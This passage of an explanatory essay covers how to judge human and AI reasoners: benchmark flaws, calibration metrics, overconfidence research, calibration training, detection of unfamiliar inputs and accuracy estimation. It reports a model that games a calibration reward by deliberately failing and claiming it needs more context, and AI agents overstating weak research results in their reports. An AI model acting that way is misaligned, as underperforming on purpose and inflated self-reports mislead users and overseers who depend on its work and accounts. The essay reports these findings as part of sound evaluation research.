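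The second objection concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of people had to cross a river under restrictions on who could be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, but the test counted the models' failure to find one as an error.

These objections don't explain all the failures. The models were already failing at ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Accumulated slips could explain that, since even 99.5% accuracy on each move would leave only a 0.6% chance of getting all 1,023 right. But one model that could solve a five-disc tower in 31 moves failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Neither the output limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of river crossings with more than two pairs, which would make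 this a failure to transfer.

Before blaming the reasoner, a judge should confirm that each problem has a solution and that a complete answer fits within the limits. Asking for the answer in another form also helps. The judge should also count refusals separately. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and this alone lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

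The software around a model can make an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the program that connects the model to the games and lets it carry notes forward. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. That title overstates the case, because the model still had to play the games. Measuring how much the harness contributed would require running several models with both harnesses.

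A model's effort setting also affects its score. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its family score on mathematical and algorithmic problems fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision problems fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A test result for a model at high effort is therefore poor evidence about the same model at low effort, at least for mathematics.

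### From performance to competence

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Tests measure performance. A failure may come from a time limit, a length limit or a confusing format, and a success may come from a shortcut or memory.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. These subjects can't explain how they reached an answer, so psychologists have to change the conditions and see how the behaviour changes.

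The interview also mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. His owner sincerely believed the horse could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst kept the questions the same but changed who asked them and where they stood. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or he couldn't see the questioner. He had learned to stop tapping when people unconsciously changed their posture.

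Someone judging a reasoner can also give away the expected answer. A referral letter that names the suspected illness makes it hard to tell whether the consultant would have recognised it, and a lawyer who asks a model to confirm a reading of a statute reveals which reading the lawyer expects. It is better to leave out the expected answer, or to ask the question once for each possible answer, suggesting a different one each time, and see whether the conclusion changes.

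For most decisions, performance under realistic conditions matters more than competence. A lawyer, for example, needs to know whether a model can handle a particular kind of statute with her firm's software and settings, not whether it understands law in some deep sense. She could take a well-known statute that the model analyses correctly, rewrite one exemption, and ask the model to restate the new clause before applying it to a client's case. If the restatement is right but the conclusion still follows the old exemption, the model is relying on the familiar law. She should also change something irrelevant, such as the client's name, and check that the conclusion stays the same.

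The hospital manager can't rewrite an illness, but could test the consultant on records of old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, with the outcome removed. The cases should include patients who turned out to have something else. Ten right answers out of ten would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a consultant who gets a quarter of such cases wrong still has about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

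## Asking the reasoner how sure it is, and why the answer misleads

The simplest way to judge a conclusion is to ask the reasoner how likely it is to be right. That would be nearly enough if reasoners could tell their good answers from their bad ones. Many can do this to some extent on familiar work, but they tend to be too confident on unfamiliar work. Even honest, modest reasoners can have this problem.

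### Why an error can be invisible to the person who makes it

Checking an answer often takes the same knowledge as finding it. Someone who doesn't know how carrying works in base 9 will make the same mistake again when checking the sum. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning made this argument about incompetence in general. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) reports that psychologists call this a "double curse", because people who don't know enough to get something right also don't know enough to see their mistake.

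Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because people also overlook errors they could easily detect. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people immediately think of 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. University students can do that sum, yet about half of those at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the puzzle wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective universities. The wrong answer came to them so easily that they didn't check it.

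Professional training doesn't prevent this. In a 1969 study, experts in research methods, including two authors of statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic experiments. They knew how to calculate the right size, but they relied on intuition and chose badly.

Confidence often depends more on how well information fits together than on how good it is. Kahneman and Klein warn that people therefore become overconfident when weak evidence is consistent. A consultant who reads three letters suggesting the same diagnosis may feel surer than after reading one, even if two of the doctors copied the diagnosis from the third.

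Kahneman had experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching the field tests and interviewing a candidate, he felt he knew the person and could predict how well they would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate, which he called the illusion of validity. His experience suggests that telling experts about their poor overall record may not make them less confident about the case in front of them.

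People also have trouble seeing what influenced their answers. Suppose you ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask another group the same question with $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, because the first number brings expensive or cheap cars to mind. People in such experiments confidently deny that the first number affected them.

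Kahneman and Klein conclude that no "subjective marker" distinguishes correct intuitions from those produced by a rough rule of thumb. Either kind comes to mind as a single answer, with no sign of its source.

### What experts can notice

They make one exception for genuine experts, who can often recognise that a case is anomalous. Some physicians, for example, sense that a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The exception is consistent with their view of confidence, because the physician is comparing the patient with patterns learned from earlier patients, whereas judging one's own confidence means working out where an answer came from, which even experts seem to be bad at.

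The hospital manager may therefore learn more by asking the consultant what doesn't fit about this patient than by asking how sure they are. But the consultant can only notice departures from patterns they have learned. An expert's failure to find anything unusual about a case is good evidence only if the expert has seen enough similar cases to recognize an unusual one.

It also helps to ask the reasoner who would know more about the case. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals who are good at declining questions outside their competence also know who the better experts are. A weather forecaster knows that colleagues elsewhere understand their local conditions better, and a structural engineer knows which problems to leave to engineers who work with other materials. A consultant who can name the right specialist and say what that person would add probably has some idea of where their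 own competence ends.

### Feeling like an expert

Psychologists test for overclaiming, or claiming knowledge one doesn't have, by asking people about things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some of the concepts were fictitious did not weaken this link, so they doubt that people were just trying to impress.

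In another experiment, the researchers raised people's opinion of their own knowledge of geography. Those people then claimed to be familiar with places that don't exist. This is the best evidence that feeling like an expert can cause overclaiming, since the other studies only showed that the two go together.

Actual knowledge has the opposite effect. A later paper by the same researchers, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 studies and found that the more people knew about a topic, the less likely they were to overclaim. The newsletter of the journal that published the paper (OBHDP, 2024) describes this protection as modest.

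People are most at risk when they feel like experts on a topic but know little about it. A successful specialist can be in this position when asked about a neighbouring subject. In the 2015 studies, however, people who thought highly of their knowledge of biology overclaimed specifically in biology. So a cardiologist's confidence in her cardiology may not make her much more likely to overclaim about tax law. She is probably at more risk with a lung disease, if she thinks of it as part of what she knows.

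A judge can use the same method by asking a person about a plausible test or syndrome that doesn't exist, or a model about an invented clause of a statute. Claiming to know the invented item is a bad sign, but passing this check proves much less, because a person can know all the right terms and still reason badly.

### Experts outside their own fields

Ballantyne calls judging matters outside one's expertise "epistemic trespassing". His leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and concluded that it didn't work, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

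Experts can also step outside their field without noticing, because many questions draw on more than one. In Ballantyne's account, an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Explaining the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so an expert in only one of these fields lacks some of the evidence or skill required. Ballantyne argues that experts who realise this should become less confident, even if they have no idea what the missing evidence would show, unless they have good reason to think the gap doesn't matter.

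He considers three reasons an expert might give:

- **The other field has nothing relevant to contribute.** People can reasonably believe this about astrology, but it usually takes a lot of knowledge about a field to be sure that it is worthless.
- **My own evidence settles the question.** If so, the expert should be able to explain why informed people still disagree about it.
- **My skills carry over.** They may, but the expert usually has no track record in the new field. If a classical pianist claims to be able to play jazz like Oscar Peterson, we would want to hear some jazz. General habits such as considering alternative explanations also depend on background knowledge, because a newcomer may not know what the alternatives are.

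Ballantyne does mention some successful transfer. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other subjects did worse than specialists in American history, but the historians as a group did better than the students. If a judge can't find the right specialist, an expert from a related field may still be the best available.

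In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objects that it is often unclear who is trespassing. The biologist Richard Dawkins is one of Ballantyne's examples, because he writes about religion without engaging with philosophers of religion. Smith asks why philosophers should own that subject rather than clergy or sociologists. Communities of experts largely certify their own members. Chemists can back up their claims by making useful things happen with chemicals, but some fields have no comparable test. A group could hold on to a subject for years without real expertise in it, which Smith calls squatting.

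He also thinks Ballantyne neglects the benefits outsiders bring. In one study, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make workers more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci was right about the value of masks when official health agencies were wrong.

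Smith is right that professional titles are a poor way to draw boundaries. The tests on materials showed a similar problem with subject labels. But Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, which can be much narrower than an academic discipline, so his main argument doesn't depend on which profession has authority over religion. A judge can still ask what evidence and skills a question requires, and which of them the expert has.

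The benefits Smith describes are mostly a reason to listen to outsiders' ideas. Ballantyne can accept that, because he objects only to outsiders holding confident answers, not to their investigating the questions. Someone deciding whether to rely on an outsider's answer needs to know how often such answers are right. Neither Tufekci's success nor Pauling's failure can show that, because Smith and Ballantyne chose these examples to make a point.

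An expert can also avoid the problem by giving a conditional answer. The consultant might say that a drug should help if the genetic test result is correct, and let a geneticist judge whether it is. The hospital manager then knows which part of the conclusion still needs support.

### How to measure a model's stated confidence

Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and compare its stated confidence with its results. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups, or bins, with similar stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

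ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *n*) × |accuracy*ₘ* − confidence*ₘ*|,

where *nₘ* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *n* is the total.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 60 answers and gets 51 of them right, or 85%. It states 55% confidence in another 40 and gets 26 right, or 65%. The model is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 points in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 10 points. Its average confidence is 79% and its overall accuracy is 77%, a difference of only 2 points, because the two gaps mostly cancel out.

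A low ECE can hide serious problems. The reasoner described earlier states 90% confidence in every answer but gets only 60% of the unfamiliar cases right. All its answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is just the overall gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which is 1.5 points. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. This reasoner scores 0.5 because all its answers have the same stated confidence.

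*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in use in 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test and when judging whether other answers were false. They were mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them.

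These tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test in which they could change only the difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and the minimum age the person reached, and the model guesses the age at death. It also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

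The averages conceal a large difference between models that reason at length before answering and ordinary chat models.

| Models on LifeEval | Stated confidence | Actual probability | ECE | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 3.7 points | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 15.0 points | 0.48 |

Reasoning may not be the only cause of this difference, because some of the chat models were smaller or older. LifeEval also doesn't test unfamiliar problems. Life tables are public and the models may have seen them in training, so a model that does well on LifeEval could still do badly on problems where it has no such figures.

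### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found it in language models too. They think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

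A small model of the process shows how this works. Suppose a reasoner gets 60% of questions right overall and can only partly tell which ones are hard. The sensible thing to do is to stay fairly close to 60%, moving up or down only as far as the clues justify. If *p* is the actual chance of getting a question right, the average stated confidence is then

60% + *r*(*p* − 60%),

where *r* is between 0 (no idea which questions are hard) and 1 (perfect knowledge). Subtracting *p* gives overconfidence of (1 − *r*)(60% − *p*). With *r* at one half, the reasoner states 40% on questions with a 20% chance of success, and 75% on questions with a 90% chance. Confidence is 20 points too high on the hard questions and 15 points too low on the easy ones, yet it is right on average over the whole set.

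In LifeEval, the actual probability rose by 82.4 points between the hardest and easiest tasks, while confidence rose by 46.3, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.56. Noise of this kind would leave average confidence correct, but the chat models were almost 14 points overconfident across the whole test, so something else must also have raised their confidence.

The same effect complicates the argument about the double curse. If people have only a rough idea of how well they did, those who did worst will overestimate themselves the most, even if they are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. Michael and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Krueger and Mueller, who attributed people's errors to this effect and a general tendency to think oneself better than average. So the fact that weak performers overestimate themselves doesn't alone show that they lack the knowledge to check their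 work, though some people do, such as someone who has never learned base 9.

Cases outside a reasoner's domain tend to be hard for that reasoner, often in ways the reasoner can't see. We should therefore expect even a modest reasoner with a good record to be overconfident about them. The reasoner needs better information about which cases are hard. Asking for more humility won't solve the problem, because it would lower the stated confidence in every case, including easy ones where it may already be too low.

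### Evidence on newer models

Most of the detailed measurements come from models that are now at least a year old, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) argues that poor calibration remains a central problem and that training contributes to it. If training rewards a right answer but gives nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", it encourages the model to guess. The paper also cites evidence that models invent medical information more often about rare conditions, which have little coverage in the training data. A model's confident opinion on a rare illness is therefore less reliable than an equally confident opinion on a common one.

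A more encouraging result comes from a physics test that Clark describes in the newsletter *Import AI*. An AI agent receives a sample of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment, and a simulator of how heat moves through the sample. It can design four more experiments before it has to estimate properties such as conductivity and give a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The simulator may be wrong, for instance because it leaves out a glued joint in the real sample. An agent that trusts the simulator could then report a narrow range that misses the true value.

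When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting. So the best current models can sometimes cope when a standard tool doesn't fit the case, which is similar to what Kahneman and Klein say about genuine experts. But these agents could run experiments and compare the results with the simulator's predictions. A model analysing an unfamiliar statute has no equivalent way to find out that its usual approach doesn't apply.

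### Whether trained confidence survives a change of domain

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In ordinary RLVR, the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a confident guess costs nothing. The usual remedy is a penalty of (*s* − *c*)², where *s* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's actual chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is

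(*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is smallest when *s* equals *p*, and the model can't change the second part by adjusting what it states. So the best policy on the training problems is to state the actual chance. But the model has to learn to estimate *p*, and the cues it learns from mathematics may not work elsewhere.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CALIBER* by training models only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter model, using the estimate made after answering. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, and the other two unfamiliar tests consist of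 short factual questions.

| Test | ECE before training | ECE after ordinary RLVR | ECE after CALIBER | Accuracy after CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.7 | 16.2 | 2.2 | 81.7% |
| GPQA | 24.8 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 29.8 | 41.8 | 11.1 | 57.0% |
| SimpleQA | 88.7 | 94.2 | 39.9 | 4.9% |

Ordinary RLVR made the model more accurate on all four tests but worse calibrated. CALIBER improved calibration even in subjects far from mathematics, and on GPQA calibration was almost as good as on the training subject. Its confidence estimates also helped separate right answers from wrong ones on every test, with AUROC between 0.67 and 0.86, compared with close to 0.5 after ordinary RLVR.

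The worst remaining calibration errors were on SimpleQA, where the model got only one answer in twenty right. An ECE of 39.9 points there implies that its average stated confidence was probably around 45%, about nine times its accuracy. This is much lower than the near-certainty it expressed after ordinary RLVR, so the model had learned to lower its confidence on unfamiliar questions, though not nearly enough on the hardest ones.

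Good calibration in the training domain also doesn't guarantee good calibration outside it. Finlay and colleagues trained another version of a 7-billion-parameter model with the two targets swapped, so that the first estimate had to match a single answer and the second had to match the overall success rate. On mathematics, this version's ECE was 2.4 points, slightly better than CALIBER's 2.8. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 52.9, much worse than CALIBER's 29.6.

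Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, report similar transfer from CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before it answers, without reasoning first. They also trained on mathematics alone. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ECE fell from 52 points to 10 on mathematics, from 58 to 26 on factual questions, and from 22 to 16 on code. In a 3-billion-parameter version, it fell from 66 to 14 on factual questions but only from 30 to 28 on code. A separate predictor that used the larger model's internal activity did far worse than CoCA on code, with an ECE of 71, but slightly better on factual questions, with an ECE of 21.

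When Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then only for calibration, it learned to earn the calibration reward easily by failing on purpose. Asked to find a number that would make two vectors parallel, it output a confidence of 0.3% and then a statement that it needed more context. Its confidence was well calibrated, but it had stopped attempting the problem. CoCA avoids this by training for both at the same time, applying the accuracy reward only to the answer and the calibration reward only to the confidence.

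That separation also seems important for transfer. Without it, CoCA's AUROC on code fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Finlay and colleagues tested a simplified version of CoCA that also lacked the separation, and on their larger model its AUROC on mathematics was only 0.51, despite an ECE of 2.3 points. The model's stated confidence was roughly its average accuracy for every problem.

These results are good evidence that trained confidence can transfer, at least in models of up to 30 billion parameters and on questions with definite answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test areas such as open-ended questions and summaries, where it may be unclear what counts as correct, as it often is in legal analysis. A developer who says a model is well calibrated should therefore be able to say on which kinds of question, and whether the calibration training included them.

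### When an agent reports on its own work

An AI agent that finishes a long task usually writes a report, which can express confidence without giving a probability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a new way to train AI models. Their methods were compared with a technique that human researchers had recently developed and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents nevertheless overstated their results in their write-ups.

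Agents in another study misjudged how good their research was. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no real progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues list the agents' poor sense of what was worth publishing as one cause of the failure.

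Together the two studies cover only three research problems, and they don't show why the agents overrated their work. The agents may have been unable to recognise a weak result, or they may have been imitating how people usually present research, as a success. Either way, a reader who saw only the reports would have been misled. Epoch AI could measure the exaggeration because it knew what the human method had achieved. In ordinary use nobody has that figure, so it is better to ask an agent for its raw results and a comparison with a standard method than to rely on its summary.

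### How to ask, and how to use the reply

People become less overconfident when they have to think about why they might be wrong, and in particular about what information they lack. Klein developed a simple way for teams to do this, called a premortem. The members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down the reasons. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. The exercise also makes it easier to raise doubts that a group would otherwise suppress once it has committed to a plan. The hospital manager could ask the consultant to imagine that the diagnosis was wrong and give the most likely explanation. A specific answer gives the manager something to check.

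If the manager also wants the consultant's confidence as a percentage, she needs to know how well those percentages have matched the consultant's accuracy on similar cases. She can ask for one each time the consultant judges an old case with the outcome removed. Suppose the consultant states 90% for ten unusual cases. If that confidence were justified, six or fewer right answers would happen only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Eight right answers would be much less informative, because a consultant whose real accuracy was 70% would get at least eight right about 38% of the time.

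The lawyer can do this more thoroughly, since a model will answer a hundred questions. She would need questions that courts have already settled about unfamiliar statutes, preferably too recently for the decisions to be in the model's training data. If only 70% of the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right, she should treat "90%" as about 70% for statutes of that kind. If it states 90% for nearly everything, she should ignore the number, because it can't help her decide which answers to check.

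## Detecting unfamiliar cases and estimating accuracy without the answers

Stated confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar problems, so it would help to know which problems are unfamiliar. Someone with a batch of new cases may also want to estimate, before anyone knows the answers, how many a reasoner will get right. Researchers have developed methods for both tasks. Most are for models, because they need access to internal activity or many repeated answers, but their limits also apply to judging people.

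### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

Whether a case is familiar does not determine whether a model answers it correctly. For example, a model that has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs may label an unfamiliar kind of photograph correctly and a familiar kind incorrectly.

| Picture | Familiar? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear photo of a cat | Yes | Almost always right |
| A blurred photo, like many in training, that could show either animal | Yes | Often wrong |
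| A cartoon of a cat | No | Probably right, if the model relies on the shape of the ears |
| A photo of an aeroplane | No | Always wrong, because the model can only answer "cat" or "dog" |

In law, too, a model may easily answer a question about a new statute written in plain language but do badly on a well-known clause that courts have interpreted in conflicting ways.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that some standard detectors measure how uncertain a model is between the categories it knows, and others measure whether its internal activity looks unusual, but neither kind measures whether the case is unfamiliar. They also point out that flagging every unfamiliar case is often the wrong goal, since a model that reads handwritten digits should be able to read typed ones too. When they trained an image model to be uncertain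 about a broad set of outside pictures, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by over 10%.

### Detectors that use the model's probabilities and internal activity

The simplest detector uses the model's highest class probability. A classifier gives each category *k* a score *zₖ* and turns the scores into probabilities:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*).

If the scores are 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is about 95%. The detector flags a case if the highest probability is below a threshold. More elaborate detectors often do no better.

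The probabilities have to add up to one over the categories the model knows, which leaves no probability for "neither". They depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1 and −2 also give 95% for "cat", even if both are low because the picture shows an aeroplane. In tests of 14 image models, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too.

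They found the same problem in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model was about 96% accurate on familiar examples, but the detector also classified over 90% of the examples from two other datasets as familiar. One of those datasets poses the same kind of problem using sentences from a different source, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. If so, failing to flag them as unfamiliar didn't necessarily let many errors through.

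Long training can also make the highest probability less informative. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that late training made models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. One image model still had low confidence on pictures near the boundary between two categories after 60 passes through the data, but it had almost no low-confidence pictures left after 200.

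A second kind of detector measures how far a case lies from the training data in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers *e*(*x*) that the model computes for a case *x* just before its final answer. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Compute *e*(*x*) for every training example.
2. Average the results within each category *c* to get a centre, *μ_c*.
3. Record how the examples vary around their centres in a covariance matrix, Σ.
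4. For a new case, find the squared distance to the nearest centre:

*D*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − *μ_c*) Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ_c*)ᵀ.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which familiar cases vary a lot. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A new case that is 5 units from the centre on only the first number gets a squared distance of 25, but one that is 5 units away on only the second gets a squared distance of 1.

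This detector can't pick up a difference that the model never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector rated a random dog picture as more suspicious than a random familiar one 54% of the time (an AUROC of 0.54), barely better than guessing. Training had never required the model to tell cats from dogs, so its representations of them largely overlapped.

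To see how well any distance formula could do, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the internal representations of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even though it had trained on the unfamiliar pictures, the classifier couldn't fully separate them from the familiar ones. Its error was above 5% even for the largest model, which had learned from images across the internet. Most directions in the representation were also irrelevant to detection. Keeping only the useful ones raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the best choice for one set of pictures made detection worse on others. In the tests on materials, distance from the training data predicted error only on average.

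One remedy is to add an "anything else" category and train the model on examples of it, but the model can still miss unfamiliar things that resemble a category it knows. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The model then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

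Another remedy is to model the familiar cases and flag anything improbable. Suppose familiar cases have values that average 0 and unfamiliar ones have values that average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases treats −2 and 2 as equally improbable. But if both groups are equally common, a case at −2 is almost certainly familiar, while a case at 2 is probably unfamiliar. We would have to know something about the unfamiliar cases in advance to use that difference.

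### Disagreement between models and between repeated answers

Separately trained models may give different answers where their training did not settle the question. To measure this, researchers use entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The disagreement is the entropy of the models' average probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies. For two models that sort pictures into cats and dogs:

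| Probability of "cat" from each model | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 95% and 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

This measure improves on the highest probability because it distinguishes a blurred picture, on which both models are unsure, from a picture on which each is confident of a different answer. However, it is zero whenever the models make the same confident mistake, such as when two cat-and-dog models both classify an aeroplane as a dog.

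More training data can make this detector worse. With enough familiar examples, models of the same type tend to learn the same rule and stop disagreeing, even on unfamiliar cases. When Li and colleagues gave a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks more training data, detection got worse until it was almost as poor as with a single model. They varied only the classifier's final layer, so fully separate networks might keep disagreeing for longer.

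Language models need a different measure, because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy starts with repeated answers to one question and groups those that mean the same. The usual test is that two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can check. If *p_g* is the share of answers in group *g*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p_g* log₂ *p_g*.

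Suppose the lawyer asks a model ten times how long her client has to file a claim. The model answers six years seven times, three years twice and one year once, wording each answer differently. Grouped by meaning, the answers have a semantic entropy of about 1.16 bits. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, even though most of them agree.

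If all ten of the model's answers are "six years", the semantic entropy is zero, whether or not that is correct. This matters most for strong models, whose remaining errors tend to be consistent, as GPT-6.2 Astra's were in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Second opinions from people have the same weakness. Three consultants who trained in the same department may agree because they learned the same mistake. In both cases, disagreement is a good reason to check the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

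### Estimating accuracy by reweighting old cases

Someone who knows how a reasoner did on old cases can estimate its accuracy in a new setting by counting each old case in proportion to how much more common it is there. Let *a*(*x*) be the reasoner's accuracy on cases of type *x*, and let *p*_old(*x*) and *p*_new(*x*) be the share of such cases in each setting. Then

new accuracy = Σ *p*_new(*x*) *a*(*x*) = Σ *p*_old(*x*) × [*p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)] × *a*(*x*).

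The second form is an average over old cases in which each counts *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*) times. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Suppose a legal model answered 100 questions with known answers and got 84 right. A new client's questions will be 30% about contracts and 70% about property.

| Subject | Old questions | Right | Share in new setting | Weight | Weighted right answers |
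|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 80 | 72 | 30% | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 27 |
| Property | 20 | 12 | 70% | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 | 42 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 100% | | 69 |

The estimate is 69%, well below the old 84%. It is less certain than a typical estimate from 100 questions because 20 of them carry most of the weight. By a standard formula, the weighted sample is equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted questions.

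The method depends on two assumptions. The first is overlap, which means that every type of case in the new setting also appears among the old ones. Suppose the new client's questions are 30% about contracts, 50% about property and 20% about tax, and the model has never answered a tax question with a known answer. The tax weight would be 0.20 / 0, which is undefined. We can still estimate accuracy on contracts and property from the old cases, but overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 77%, depending on how many tax questions the model gets right.

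*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that lack of overlap is typical of the complex data in modern machine learning. Hardly any long text or detailed image appears twice, so people have to group cases by a few features, as with contracts and property. The estimate is then right only if the model's accuracy within each group also stays the same. If the new property questions are harder than the old ones, the 69% estimate will be too high.

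The second assumption is that the right answers have not changed. Suppose the hospital manager is evaluating a simple rule that diagnoses an illness in everyone with a certain symptom. In the old records, 32% of patients had the symptom, and half of those had the illness. So did about 6% of patients without the symptom, and the rule was right 80% of the time. Now 56% of patients have the symptom, for one of two reasons:

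- **More people have the symptom, but it means the same as before.** Half of the patients with the symptom are still ill, and the rule's accuracy falls to 69%.
- **There is an outbreak.** The illness has become more common, but it causes the symptom as often as it did before. About 86% of patients with the symptom are now ill, and the rule's accuracy stays at 80%.

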